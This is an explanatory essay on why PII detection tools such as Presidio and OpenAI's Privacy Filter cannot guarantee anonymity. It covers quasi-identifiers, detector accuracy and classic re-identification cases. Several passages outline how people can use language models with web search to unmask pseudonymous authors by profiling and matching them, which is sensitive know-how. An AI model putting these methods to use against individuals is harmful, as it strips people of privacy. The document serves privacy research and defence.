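# Why detecting personal identifiers cannot stop language models from revealing who someone is

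## What PII filters are for and what counts as revealing who someone is

Personally identifiable information (PII) is data that can show which person a record or text is about. Hospitals, courts, companies and public bodies hold a lot of text that contains PII, such as medical notes, judgments, e-mail, support chats and, more recently, conversations with AI assistants. They may store this text, share it with outside researchers, or use it to train a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Before doing so, they can use software to find and remove names, phone numbers, card numbers and similar items.

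Definitions of PII differ widely. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), guidance for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the US government's definition, which covers any information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity "either alone or when combined with other information". California's original law on data breaches was much narrower. It listed social security numbers, driver's licences and financial accounts but left out e-mail addresses and telephone numbers, because legislators had identity theft in mind. Software can apply a list like this, but it cannot easily apply the broad definition, because it would have to weigh every fact in a text against every other fact.

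An entity-level PII filter finds spans of text that belong to a fixed list of categories, and either replaces them with a placeholder or a blank, which is called masking, or blocks the whole text. A current example is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April. It has eight categories: private persons' names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In the sample OpenAI published with it, Maya Chen writes to a colleague about a product launch. The filter replaces both names, her e-mail address, her phone number and a project file number with labels. It also masks the launch date, which does not seem to identify any private person.

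PII filters are useful for removing leaked card numbers and passwords, which can do harm even when the reader doesn't know whose they are. A filter can remove them without having to determine what would identify a person. But it is a mistake to treat the masked text as anonymous.

### Identifiers and the reader's knowledge

A direct identifier, such as a passport number or a full name with an address, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier is a fact that many people share but that helps to single out one of them when combined with other facts. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) give examples including gender, nationality, employer, city of residence, acquaintances, places visited and number of criminal convictions. They marked the text that an editor would have to mask in 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to hide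 the identity of the person concerned. They say that quasi-identifiers do not fit a fixed list of types. A tool that looks for fixed categories therefore misses things like a profession or a description of someone's appearance. It also removes too much, because a substantial share of the dates, places and other listed items in the judgments could have stayed without noticeably affecting the risk of identification.

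An invented passage, of the sort people post on forums or type to a chatbot, makes the difficulty concrete:

> I teach chemistry at the only secondary school in a harbour town of 12,000. My twins start there this autumn. Before teaching, I spent fifteen years on trawlers.

It contains no name, phone number, account number or address. A filter that defines dates broadly might mask "this autumn", but the subject, the school, the trawlers and the twins would remain.

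Whether those facts identify the writer depends on auxiliary information, which is whatever a reader already knows or can look up about the people a text might concern. Garfinkel and colleagues give the example of a hospital dataset that lists names, medical numbers, rooms, times and test results. If the hospital deletes the names and numbers, anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can join the two and put the names back. The hospital can't find out whether a second list exists, so Garfinkel and colleagues advise agencies to write "de-identification" instead of "anonymization". For the chemistry teacher, the auxiliary information might be the staff page of the school's website, or an old story in the local paper about a fisherman who retrained.

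A writer's anonymity set is the group of people who fit everything that a text reveals, given the reader's auxiliary information. The term comes from research on communication networks. In *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) define anonymity as not being identifiable within such a set, and stress that the set depends on what an attacker knows. They were concerned with senders and recipients of messages and deliberately left the content of the messages aside. For a reader who cannot tell which country the passage comes from, the set may include chemistry teachers in many ports, while for a parent at the school it probably contains one person. Both readers see the same words, so inspecting the words alone cannot show how large the set is.

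Pfitzmann and Hansen add that the set normally only shrinks, because attackers do not normally forget. If the teacher mentions next month that the twins play the fiddle, the set gets smaller, and the teacher can enlarge it again only by planting false information.

### Where a filter can stand

A developer can filter phone numbers and other personal identifiers out of text before training a model on it, to keep the model from memorising them. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, object that this approach assumes people can formally specify what is private and software can find and remove it. That assumption holds for credit card numbers, which have a format, but not for much of what people tell one another in prose. In one of their examples, Alice texts two friends about her divorce and one of them, Bob, keeps discussing it, so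 deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave the news in Bob's.

Filters can also mask parts of a prompt before it leaves the user's computer or the employer's network. OpenAI's filter is small enough to run on a laptop, partly for this purpose. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* that providers store what users type and may use it to update the model. A detail from one user's prompt could then appear in a later answer to someone else. Prompts often contain PII because people use models in sensitive lines of work, according to *PANOPTICON* (2026), a work on test data for privacy leakage.

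In output scanning, a filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it and can block or mask parts of it. Garfinkel and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for government data, in which a system takes queries and returns only answers that leak no more than policy allows. They warn that small leaks add up, so answers that are harmless individually may be harmful together.

The last position is the release of transcripts to other people, where mistakes are hardest to undo because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals, 125 of them scientists. The participants had consented, and Anthropic had redacted certain details. Li, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), used language models with web search to re-identify some of the scientists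 by linking their transcripts to particular real people, and found that at least some of the redacted details were easy to recover. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's attack to all 1,250 transcripts and kept 53, about four per cent, in which it could be verified that the attack had found the interviewee or a small group, such as one scientific article's co-authors. Most of the interviewees stayed hidden from this attack, though a stronger one could identify more.

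### Three different failures

Discussions of privacy and language models often mix up three problems, and a PII filter affects each one differently.

Given the right prompt, a model may repeat an identifier that it memorised from its training data. Brown and colleagues report that an attack on the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. Smith and colleagues found in their survey of such attacks that memorisation increases with model size and with how often a passage recurs in the training text. A filter that uses a list of entity types can address this failure directly, because the identifier is a span of text, usually with a recognisable shape, that the filter can remove before training or mask in the answer.

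In attribute inference, by contrast, a model works out a fact about a person that the text does not state. The chemistry teacher, for example, spent fifteen years at sea before qualifying to teach and now has children old enough for secondary school, which suggests an age of forty or more. A model can estimate this without having memorised anything about the teacher, and *PANOPTICON* likewise distinguishes leakage by inference from leakage by memorisation. Such clues need not belong to any category on a filter's list, and they can also appear in text that a model writes. In the experiments of *InferPriv* (2026), AI assistants with access to users' personal details wrote routine messages for them, and the recipient then tried to guess sensitive attributes. Across five models, correct guesses from indirect clues exceeded outright disclosures by 16.8 percentage points on average. Instructing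 the assistants to protect privacy reduced both but did not eliminate correct guesses.

Inference can hurt people whom nobody has named. Pilán and colleagues imagine a set of court cases in which everyone of a certain nationality received the same verdict. A reader who knows that a neighbour of that nationality is in the set can infer the neighbour's verdict without knowing which case is theirs.

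A model can, however, guess a personal detail correctly without anything having leaked. *Hubble* (2025) is a suite of models built to study memorisation, some trained with made-up biographies and some without. The standard models, which had never seen the biographies, still produced a person's nationality from the name alone fairly often, because names and nationalities go together in ordinary text. Garfinkel and colleagues would not count that as a breach. Under their plain-language definition, confidentiality fails when using a person's own data improves an inference about that person, which excludes anything that could be concluded from the general population.

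The remaining failure is naming the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) describe this as profiling followed by matching. Profiling means collecting what the posts reveal about their author, and matching means searching for a known individual who fits. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, removed names, handles and personal links from the profiles, and gave the stripped profiles to a model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 users and named the wrong person 25 times. Each profile cost one to four dollars.

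Two features of the set-up made the attack easier. People who publish a link to their real name have often not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. When they stripped out identifiers, they also left in the names of acquaintances, which an ordinary filter might have masked. Even so, much of what remained, such as interests and demographic facts, does not appear on any list of direct identifiers. A filter can mask a name in the model's output, but someone who runs a model on their own machine has no such filter to get past.

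### The argument and its critics

The case against relying on these filters has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An entity-level filter judges spans by category.
2. Whether a text identifies someone depends on the combination of facts in it, on the population, and on what the reader knows.
3. Language models supply knowledge, inference and search.
4. So no span-level rule can guarantee that identity stays hidden.

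The makers of newer filters object that premise 1 describes old software. OpenAI's model reads the surrounding words and tries to tell a private individual's details from public ones, which a pattern for phone numbers cannot do. This is an improvement, but the categories are still fixed. OpenAI states that the filter identifies only spans that match the labels it was trained on, and that changing the labels requires further training. Brown and colleagues would add that whether a fact is private often depends on who told it to whom, which the text may not record.

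Pilán and colleagues also describe another family of tools that provides a better counterexample. These tools mask any term, whatever its type, according to how much it adds to the risk of disclosure, alone or together with other terms. Premise 1 does not apply to them, but they do need an assumption about the reader. One such method, C-sanitize, assumes an adversary whose background knowledge is every public web page that search engines index. That assumption does not cover a colleague who remembers the teacher's first day at the school, so the conclusion still applies to these tools because of premise 2.

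Premise 2 has been criticized as too broad. Privacy advocates often say that 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone, since 33 yes-or-no answers that each halve the field can pick one person out of about 8.6 billion. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained in *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011) that people were misusing this figure to argue that virtually all information is PII. The complaint is fair as a point about rule-making, because if everything counts as PII, a filter can leave nothing in, but it does not show that the premise is false. Garfinkel and colleagues accept that "all information is potentially identifying information" and conclude that agencies must set priorities, weighing privacy threats against the accuracy of the data.

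The dispute over premise 3 is mostly about the size of the risk. Models can recall facts from training (their parametric knowledge), draw conclusions from clues and, with search tools, check a guess against the web. Lermen and colleagues do not claim that models notice more than a skilled investigator would, but the work now costs less. Sceptics question how often anyone does it. ITIF (2014) argued that there was no evidence that people routinely re-identified the de-identified survey data that researchers share. That was long before a model could search the web for a few dollars, and people who re-identify others for bad reasons seldom say so publicly. Still, the 53 transcripts out of 1,250 show that a working attack can leave most people in a collection unnamed.

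A defender of filters can accept the conclusion without much concern, because few safety measures offer a guarantee. OpenAI does not claim that its filter does. It describes the filter as an aid to redaction and data minimisation, to be used alongside other protections, and lists as a possible misuse assuming that any text the filter leaves unmasked is safe to release.

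## How entity-level PII detection works

Microsoft's *Presidio* is a free toolkit for finding and masking PII, and researchers often use it as the baseline for newer detectors. Microsoft developed it, and a project called Data Privacy Stack now publishes the code. Its documentation covers each step from raw text to masked text, so it serves here as the worked example, together with an invented sentence that contains an e-mail address and a surname:

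> Write to r.marsh@example.org, or ask Marsh at the front desk.

For text, Presidio has an analyser, which finds spans, and an anonymiser, which changes them. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the analyser runs a set of recognisers, each of which detects one or more categories. Each finding consists of a category, the span's start and end positions, and a score.

### From raw text to masked text

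The simplest recognisers use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the format of a string. An e-mail address, such as r.marsh@example.org, is a run of permitted characters followed by an @ sign and a domain with a dot in it. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, the Presidio toolkit also checks each candidate address against RFC 822, a standard for e-mail.

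Card numbers have 12 to 19 digits, but so do many order numbers and tracking codes. Presidio therefore adds a checksum, an arithmetic test that the digits of a real card number must pass. The usual one is the Luhn checksum, which doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. If someone mistypes the last digit as 2, the total is 31 and the number fails.

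About one random string in ten passes the checksum by luck. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) gives the same estimate for the checksum on American bank routing numbers, so a checksum cuts false alarms to about a tenth. Some identifiers, such as American passport numbers, have no checksum, so Presidio can use only the nine digits and the words around them.

A surname has no fixed format either, and "Marsh" could refer to a person, a company or a wetland. To find names, Presidio uses named-entity recognition (NER), in which a statistical model uses the surrounding text to label words as people, places and so on. The default model comes from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. In the example, the capital letter and the verb "ask" both suggest a person, so the model will probably label "Marsh" correctly.

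Nearby words can also raise the score of a weak match. In Microsoft's tutorial *Example 6*, a pattern for US zip codes matches any five digits, so it gets a score of only 0.01. In the sentence "My zip code is 90210", the software adds 0.35 for the context word "zip", then raises the resulting 0.36 to a minimum of 0.4. Context words can also come from outside the text, such as from a database column heading.

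These scores look like probabilities, but *Hardening x402* (2026), a work on filtering payment data, describes them as heuristic weights that each recogniser assigns.

The operator sets a minimum score, and the analyser drops every finding below it. NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration*, which connects the toolkit to chatbots, uses 0.2 by default. At that setting, the toolkit masks the five digits only when the word "zip" is there. A lower threshold catches more PII but also masks more harmless text.

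The anonymiser then deletes each remaining span or replaces it with a placeholder or a scrambled code:

> Write to [e-mail address], or ask [person] at the front desk.

Placeholders can make a prompt less useful, because a model helping with a letter may address its reply to "[person]". Jathanna's tool instead replaces identifiers with invented values of the same kind before the prompt leaves the device, then restores the originals in the answer. An operator can also block the whole text.

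### The chemistry teacher again

The teacher's passage from the previous section goes through the same steps. It has no @ sign, and its only figure, 12,000, is too short for a card, phone or bank account number. The NER model finds no personal name. Presidio's location category covers the names of towns, countries and bodies of water, but the passage mentions "a harbour town" without naming it, and doesn't name the school either. The list has no category for occupations, children or past careers.

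Two phrases are borderline. Presidio's category for dates includes relative dates and periods, so it may catch "this autumn" and "fifteen years". An operator who doesn't need to mask dates can switch that category off, and then nothing in the passage counts as PII. With the category on, the result would look like this:

> I teach chemistry at the only secondary school in a harbour town of 12,000. My twins start there [date]. Before teaching, I spent [date] on trawlers.

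Changing the threshold would not mask any more of the passage, because thresholds and context words affect only spans that a recogniser has already proposed. Jathanna's tool also warns about ten fixed combinations, such as postcode, birth date and gender. But it must first recognise each part of a combination, and it cannot warn about combinations outside its list.

### Detectors in current AI products

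NVIDIA's integration can run Presidio on users' prompts, the model's answers and retrieved documents. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* describes a similar arrangement for a gateway between applications and language models. The operator chooses whether to mask or block PII, and whether to do so before, during or after the model call, or only in the logs.

Microsoft also sells PII detection as part of its Azure cloud. In its documentation, Microsoft defines PII to include any "combination of data" that can identify an individual. The service extracts entities of listed types, such as geolocations and airports, so the definition covers more than the software detects.

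OpenAI's Privacy Filter replaces separate recognisers with a single model. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model scores 33 possible labels. Each of eight PII categories has four labels, which mark the token as the beginning, inside or end of a span, or as a complete span, and the remaining label is "not PII". A second step chooses the best sequence of labels that forms complete spans. Operators can adjust this step to mask more or less text.

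A general-purpose language model can also detect and mask PII when prompted. Anthropic's *PII purifier* is a short prompt for replacing all personally identifying information with "XXX". It includes a few examples of PII, such as phone numbers and home addresses, and a warning that people may disguise PII with extra spaces or line breaks. In Anthropic's sample, Hannah tells Joe where she lives, and the model masks both names and all of the address except "Ln" (Lane).

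Because the prompt sets no closed list, a model that follows it could in principle mask the teacher's school as well. But the operator has less control, because the prompt asks for no scores, so there is no threshold to adjust, and what counts as identifying is left to the model. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *RAT-Bench* that GPT-4.1 with this prompt masked more precisely than Azure's detector, which often removed too much.

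### Where detectors go wrong

Recall is the share of true cases that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct. Microsoft warns that there is "no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and tells users to add other protections.

Unusual formats lower recall. In OpenAI's tests, its filter found 63% of the PII when identifiers contained extra spaces and 67% when digits were written as words ("two six eight"), but 98% when addresses had "[dot]" in place of a full stop. On *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark in 25 languages, Presidio found 23% of complete mentions, 7% of obfuscated ones and 2% of partial ones. It found almost nothing in many of the benchmark's categories, which lowers all three figures. Two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, scored highest overall.

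Even an ordinary phone number is hard to recognise without text that identifies it. OpenAI's filter found 32% of phone numbers that stood alone, 92% of those that followed a phrase such as "This is my home landline number", and 57% of those that came before such a phrase.

Names that are also ordinary words cause errors. A detector that masks too little may leave the surname "Marsh" in the text, while one that masks too much may remove "marsh" where it means a wetland. In one of OpenAI's tests, the text spelled out identifiers in the phonetic alphabet, and only 27% of what the filter masked was PII, partly because "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names. Jathanna reduces such false alarms with a list of words to ignore, including "Jan" for January, though this would presumably make it harder to detect the Dutch first name Jan.

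Most detectors do worse in languages other than English. When a clear clue came before the identifier, OpenAI's filter found 96% of the PII in English and between 72% and 82% in eleven other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. In a German example from *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), one detector mistook a card number for a tax number and another mistook it for a phone number. If a company blocks card numbers but only logs phone numbers, the second mistake would let the card number through.

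Over-masking is most common with dates and names. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that Presidio was less precise on names and web addresses than on e-mail addresses. Over-masking can make a medical note or contract useless to the people who need to read it.

### What the published figures measure

A single detector's results vary widely between tests. OpenAI reports high scores for its filter on one benchmark and much lower scores on another. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) ran the filter on samples that come with it. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, tested the filter on legal and medical texts.

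| Test of OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, synthetic text in six languages | 94% | 98% | OpenAI |
| SPY, synthetic legal and medical questions | 41% | 80% | OpenAI |
| 100 synthetic samples supplied with the filter | 62% | 63% | *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* |
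| Legal and medical texts | 25–27% | 64–67% | *GLiNER2-PII* |

The rows are not fully comparable because the scoring methods and labels differ. OpenAI counted tokens, so a half-masked address earned partial credit, while *GLiNER2-PII* compared systems by exact matches. SPY labels only details about the person asking the question, so a filter loses precision when it masks somebody else's name, even though most users would want that name masked. In the 100 samples, dates accounted for 44.5% of the false alarms, and non-English addresses were the largest source of misses.

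Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, show how much a detector's measured accuracy depends on the test set's labels. They relabelled a test set called AI4Privacy. Its original labels treat the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. With the same output, their own detector's score for finding social security numbers rose from 24% under the original labels to 92% under the new ones. They wrote the new labelling rules and also trained their detector on them, which favours it. Still, when two other language models judged a sample of the disputed cases, their judgments matched the new labels about 70% of the time.

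Some tools also score lower on their default settings than they could. Microsoft acknowledges in *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio* that results from the unmodified toolkit "aren't very accurate" and says that configuration can raise its combined score for precision and recall by about 30%. When OpenAI trained its filter further on a tenth of SPY's training data, both precision and recall rose to 96%. To find out how well a filter works on its own documents, an organisation has to label some of them and test the filter on them.

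### The arithmetic of misses

A recall of 95% sounds high, but it applies to each mention, and a long document may contain many. If a detector finds each mention with probability *r*, and the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all *n* mentions is *r* to the power *n*. For 20 mentions at 95% recall:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the detector catches every identifier in only about 36% of such documents. At 99% recall, that share rises to 82%. To catch every identifier in 95% of documents, a detector would need a recall of about 99.7% per mention.

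Real misses are not independent, because a detector that fails to recognise a rare surname will often miss it each time it appears. In the extreme case, where the detector finds either all 20 mentions or none, 95% of documents have every mention removed and the other 5% keep them all. Software can also mask every copy of a name that it has found once. The 36% therefore illustrates how small error rates add up, and the true figure depends on how the errors cluster.

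Recall gives every missed identifier the same weight, which Krčo and colleagues criticise. A single leftover full name can identify a patient, while a leftover appointment date may be harmless.

### Where detection is enough

Detection works best when the format is fixed and exposing the string is itself harmful, as with card numbers. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* reports perfect precision and recall for Presidio on e-mail addresses in two datasets. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), simple rules scored 100% on e-mail addresses and 95.5% on bank cards, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Hsu and Berlin tested four detectors, limiting each to false alarms in at most one of every 1,000 real chatbot conversations per category, and all four found at least 98% of e-mail addresses. Their own detector takes about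 20 milliseconds per text on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a company to scan all its traffic.

Detectors can still miss card numbers. On *PIIBench* (2026), a benchmark that combines ten public datasets, Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers, although it has a recogniser for them. This may be because invented card numbers often fail the checksum, in which case Presidio was right not to flag them as payment details. But a real customer who mistypes one digit also produces a number that fails the checksum, and a thief could probably work out the correct one. Hsu and Berlin therefore have their detector flag anything the text presents as a card number, and leave the checksum to a later step.

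## How ordinary attributes combine to single out one person

Each fact that a PII filter leaves in the chemistry teacher's message removes the people it doesn't fit from the anonymity set. When only one person is left in the set, the message identifies its writer.

Researchers often use bits to measure how much a fact narrows the set of people someone could be. Each bit halves the set, so a fact true of one person in eight provides three bits. In general, a fact true of a fraction *p* of the people in the set provides log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rare facts narrow it much more than common ones.

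### The teacher's message in bits

Suppose that 9,000 of the harbour town's 12,000 residents are adults, and that the reader knows which town it is. Picking one person out of 9,000 takes log₂ 9,000 ≈ 13.1 bits of information. If the school has three chemistry teachers, knowing the subject and the school cuts the set from 9,000 people to three, which leaves about 1.6 bits to find.

The trawlers more than make up the difference. If one adult in 50 once worked on trawlers, that fact is worth 5.6 bits. Among three teachers, chance alone would supply very few people with such a past:

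3 × 1/50 = 0.06

The chance that at least one of the writer's two colleagues also worked on trawlers is about 4%, so a reader who finds someone on the chemistry staff who used to work on trawlers can be fairly sure that person is the writer.

This calculation assumes independence, meaning that a trawling past is as common among chemistry teachers as among other adults, which is probably false. Chemistry teachers usually need a degree, and few people get one after fifteen years at sea, so the true figure may be below 0.06. It could also be higher. If the school hired through a scheme for retraining fishermen, and one in five of its teachers came that way, the chance that a colleague also fits would be 36%.

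A reader who doesn't know the town has more people to consider. Suppose the country has 40 harbour towns of this size, each with one secondary school and three chemistry teachers. Picking out one person from their 360,000 adults takes 18.5 bits of information. The same facts narrow the group to 120 teachers, of whom we would expect 120 × 1/50 = 2.4 to have worked on trawlers by chance, so the writer is probably not the only match.

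If one teacher in 200 has twins starting secondary school that autumn, the expected number of matches falls from 2.4 to 0.012, so on paper the message singles out its writer even in the whole country. To use the twins, however, the reader must find out about the children and earlier careers of 120 strangers, whereas a parent at the school may already know.

### Postcode, birth date and sex

American forms often ask for a five-digit ZIP code, a date of birth and a sex. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, estimates that the three together carry 29.7 bits of information, again assuming they are independent. The US population is between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, so there are enough combinations for everyone to have a different one. But people are not spread evenly across the combinations, and some people have the same one.

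The best-known estimate of how many people have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex comes from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), which used counts from the 1990 census. Sweeney divided each ZIP code's residents into age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a band held no more people than there were combinations, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise none of them. By this rule, 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people, were likely to be unique. The share fell to 53% when town replaced ZIP code, and to 18% when county did.

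The rule counts too many people as unique when an age band has nearly as many people as combinations. If 4,380 people fell at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37% would be alone in theirs. The rule can also count too few. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, more than the 4,380 combinations, so Sweeney counted none of them as unique, although about a third probably were.

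In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) repeated the estimate with the 2000 census. He took the number of men and women of each age in each ZIP code and assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. From this he estimated that 63% of people shared their ZIP code, sex and full birth date with no one else, compared with 61% in 1990. Golle could not explain why Sweeney's figure was 87%, because he lacked details of her method. He suggested that the 1990 census tables were too coarse, but her all-or-nothing rule probably explains much of the gap.

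Hayes (2014), a columnist for *American Scientist*, reached 87% by a different method. He assumed 5,000 men in every ZIP code and 36,500 possible birth dates, which gives 4,360 men per ZIP code whose birth date no other man there shares. But real ZIP codes differ in population, and more people live in the crowded ones, where shared birth dates are more common, so Golle's figure is the better one to quote.

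Golle also measured how much making a fact vaguer protects people. With the year of birth instead of the full date, only 0.2% of people were unique within their ZIP code, and 90% of those under 50 were in a group of 40 or more. This is the idea behind k-anonymity, which makes facts vaguer until people share them. But people who are not unique may still share their attributes with only a few others. With the county, sex and full birth date, 15% of people were unique and 44% were in a group of five or fewer.

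National averages also obscure people whose attributes are rare where they live. Sweeney found an Illinois ZIP code with only two black women, so someone who knows a woman's ZIP code, sex and race needs only one more detail that differs between the two to identify her.

### Governor Weld's hospital record

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, a Massachusetts agency, gave researchers hospital records of state employees without their names. The governor, William Weld, assured the public that patients' privacy was safe. Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, knew that Weld lived in Cambridge, and for twenty dollars she bought the city's voter list, which gave names, addresses, ZIP codes, birth dates and sexes. Six voters had Weld's birth date, and three of them were men. Of those three, only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney used his birth date, sex and ZIP code to find his hospital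 record, and sent it to his office.

The case became the standard proof that re-identification is easy. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that Weld was an exceptionally easy target. In May 1996 he collapsed at a graduation ceremony. Television stations repeated the footage, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone who had followed the news could have recognised the record without a voter list. Weld was also easier to single out because he was about 50 in a ZIP code full of students. Barth-Jones calculates that only about 6% of the thousand or so 20-year-old men there had a unique birth date.

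Barth-Jones mainly objects that the voter list covered only 55% of the city's residents. A man missing from the list could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, and the hospital record could have belonged to that man instead. Barth-Jones calls the assumption that such lists are complete "the myth of the perfect population register". Using census counts of 50-year-old men in the ZIP code, he estimates a 62% to 66% chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday.

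That range is probably too low. It treats all 150 to 175 men as possible doubles, although the voter list had already ruled out those who were on it. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If the same was true of men of Weld's age, only about 60 could have been doubles, and the chance that none of them shared his birthday was about 85%. An attacker also doesn't need a complete register if the target is known to be in the hospital data. If only one record fits, it must be the target's, even if other residents of the city share the same attributes. Barth-Jones replies that an attacker would seldom know that a private citizen was in the data, which is true of strangers but not of colleagues or relatives.

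### How likely is a match to be right?

Companies and statisticians often make a broader version of this argument. A released dataset usually covers only part of the population, so a record that seems to fit one person may belong to someone else. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated how much protection this incomplete coverage gives.

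They fitted a statistical model to a sample. The model estimates how common each value is and how strongly the attributes go together, and from this it estimates how rare a whole combination is in the full population. If a combination has probability *p* and the population has *n* people, the chance that a match is correct is:

(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / (*np*)

For the chemistry teacher, *p*, the chance that a wrong candidate also matches the detail about trawlers, is 1/50. A reader who knows the town has three candidates, so one who matches has a 98% chance of being the right person. If the reader knows only that it is one of 40 towns, there are 120 candidates and the chance falls to 38%.

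Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations they built from census and survey data, where they could check who was unique. When the model, trained on a 1% sample of each population, estimated a person's chance of being unique at above 95%, it was wrong about one time in fifteen.

They estimated a 58% chance that Weld was the only person with his ZIP code, birth date and sex, close to Barth-Jones's figure. But they put the chance that Sweeney had identified the right man at 77%, because an attacker who faces two candidates still picks the right one half the time. If the hospital data had also included Weld's number of children, which was five, the chance would have been 99.8%.

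Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, and their abstract extends the figure to all Americans. The figure does not measure how many people could be named in practice, because an attacker would have to know all 15 facts about the target, and both datasets would have to record them in the same way. The result still undermines the argument that releasing only a sample of a population protects the people in it, because a match on enough attributes is very unlikely to belong to anyone else.

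### Search logs, film ratings and places

Hospital tables have a limited number of columns, so an official can review each one and decide which are risky. Records of what people do online are much more detailed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from 657,000 users, with a number in place of each name. In the *New York Times* article *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) described how they identified one of these users. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in one housing development, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers.

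A PII filter would probably have masked "Arnold" and "Lilburn", so the case is weaker evidence against filters than its fame suggests. Someone who identified Arnold correctly could still have drawn false conclusions about her health from her searches. She had searched for "hand tremors" and "bipolar", but she told the reporters that she looked up illnesses for her friends.

In the same year, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The data contained no names or towns. Netflix told users that even if they knew all their own ratings, they "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", partly because it had released only a sample.

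Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested this with a scoring program. They gave it a few facts about a subscriber, such as films the subscriber had rated and the approximate ratings and dates. The program compared these facts with every record, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It reported a match only if the best record scored well ahead of the second best. To check for false matches, they also deleted the subscriber's record and ran the program again, and it usually reported no match.

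Eight film ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even when two were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Masking every date would not have solved the problem, because six correct films out of eight still singled out 84% of subscribers if the films were outside the 500 most popular. Narayanan and Shmatikov suggest that a chat with a colleague about films might reveal enough to identify someone.

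They also searched the Netflix data for real people, using public ratings on the film website IMDb. The site's terms limited them to a few dozen users, and they found two strong matches. They could not confirm either one and describe the result as a proof of concept, not an estimate of how many IMDb users the attack could identify. Researchers have since rerun the Netflix and AOL attacks with language models.

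People's movements are as distinctive as their tastes in film. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) analysed fifteen months of phone location data on 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position by the hour, to the nearest phone mast. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. By the paper's formula, making the data ten times coarser reduces the share of people who can be singled out by only about a fifth.

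That percentage depends on how people use their phones. In Shenzhen, China, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people and that more points raised that only to about 80%. Many users there made few calls, so the data held fewer traces of them. A larger population does not seem to make people much harder to single out, according to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*.

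Movement records from a health survey can serve as a quasi-identifier. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* tested whether a program trained on people's activity from some days could recognise the same people on other days. The program matched about 95% of the adults when it also had detailed demographic facts, but 32% when it had only age and sex besides the activity data, so much of its accuracy depended on the demographic detail.

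### Why no list of quasi-identifiers is complete

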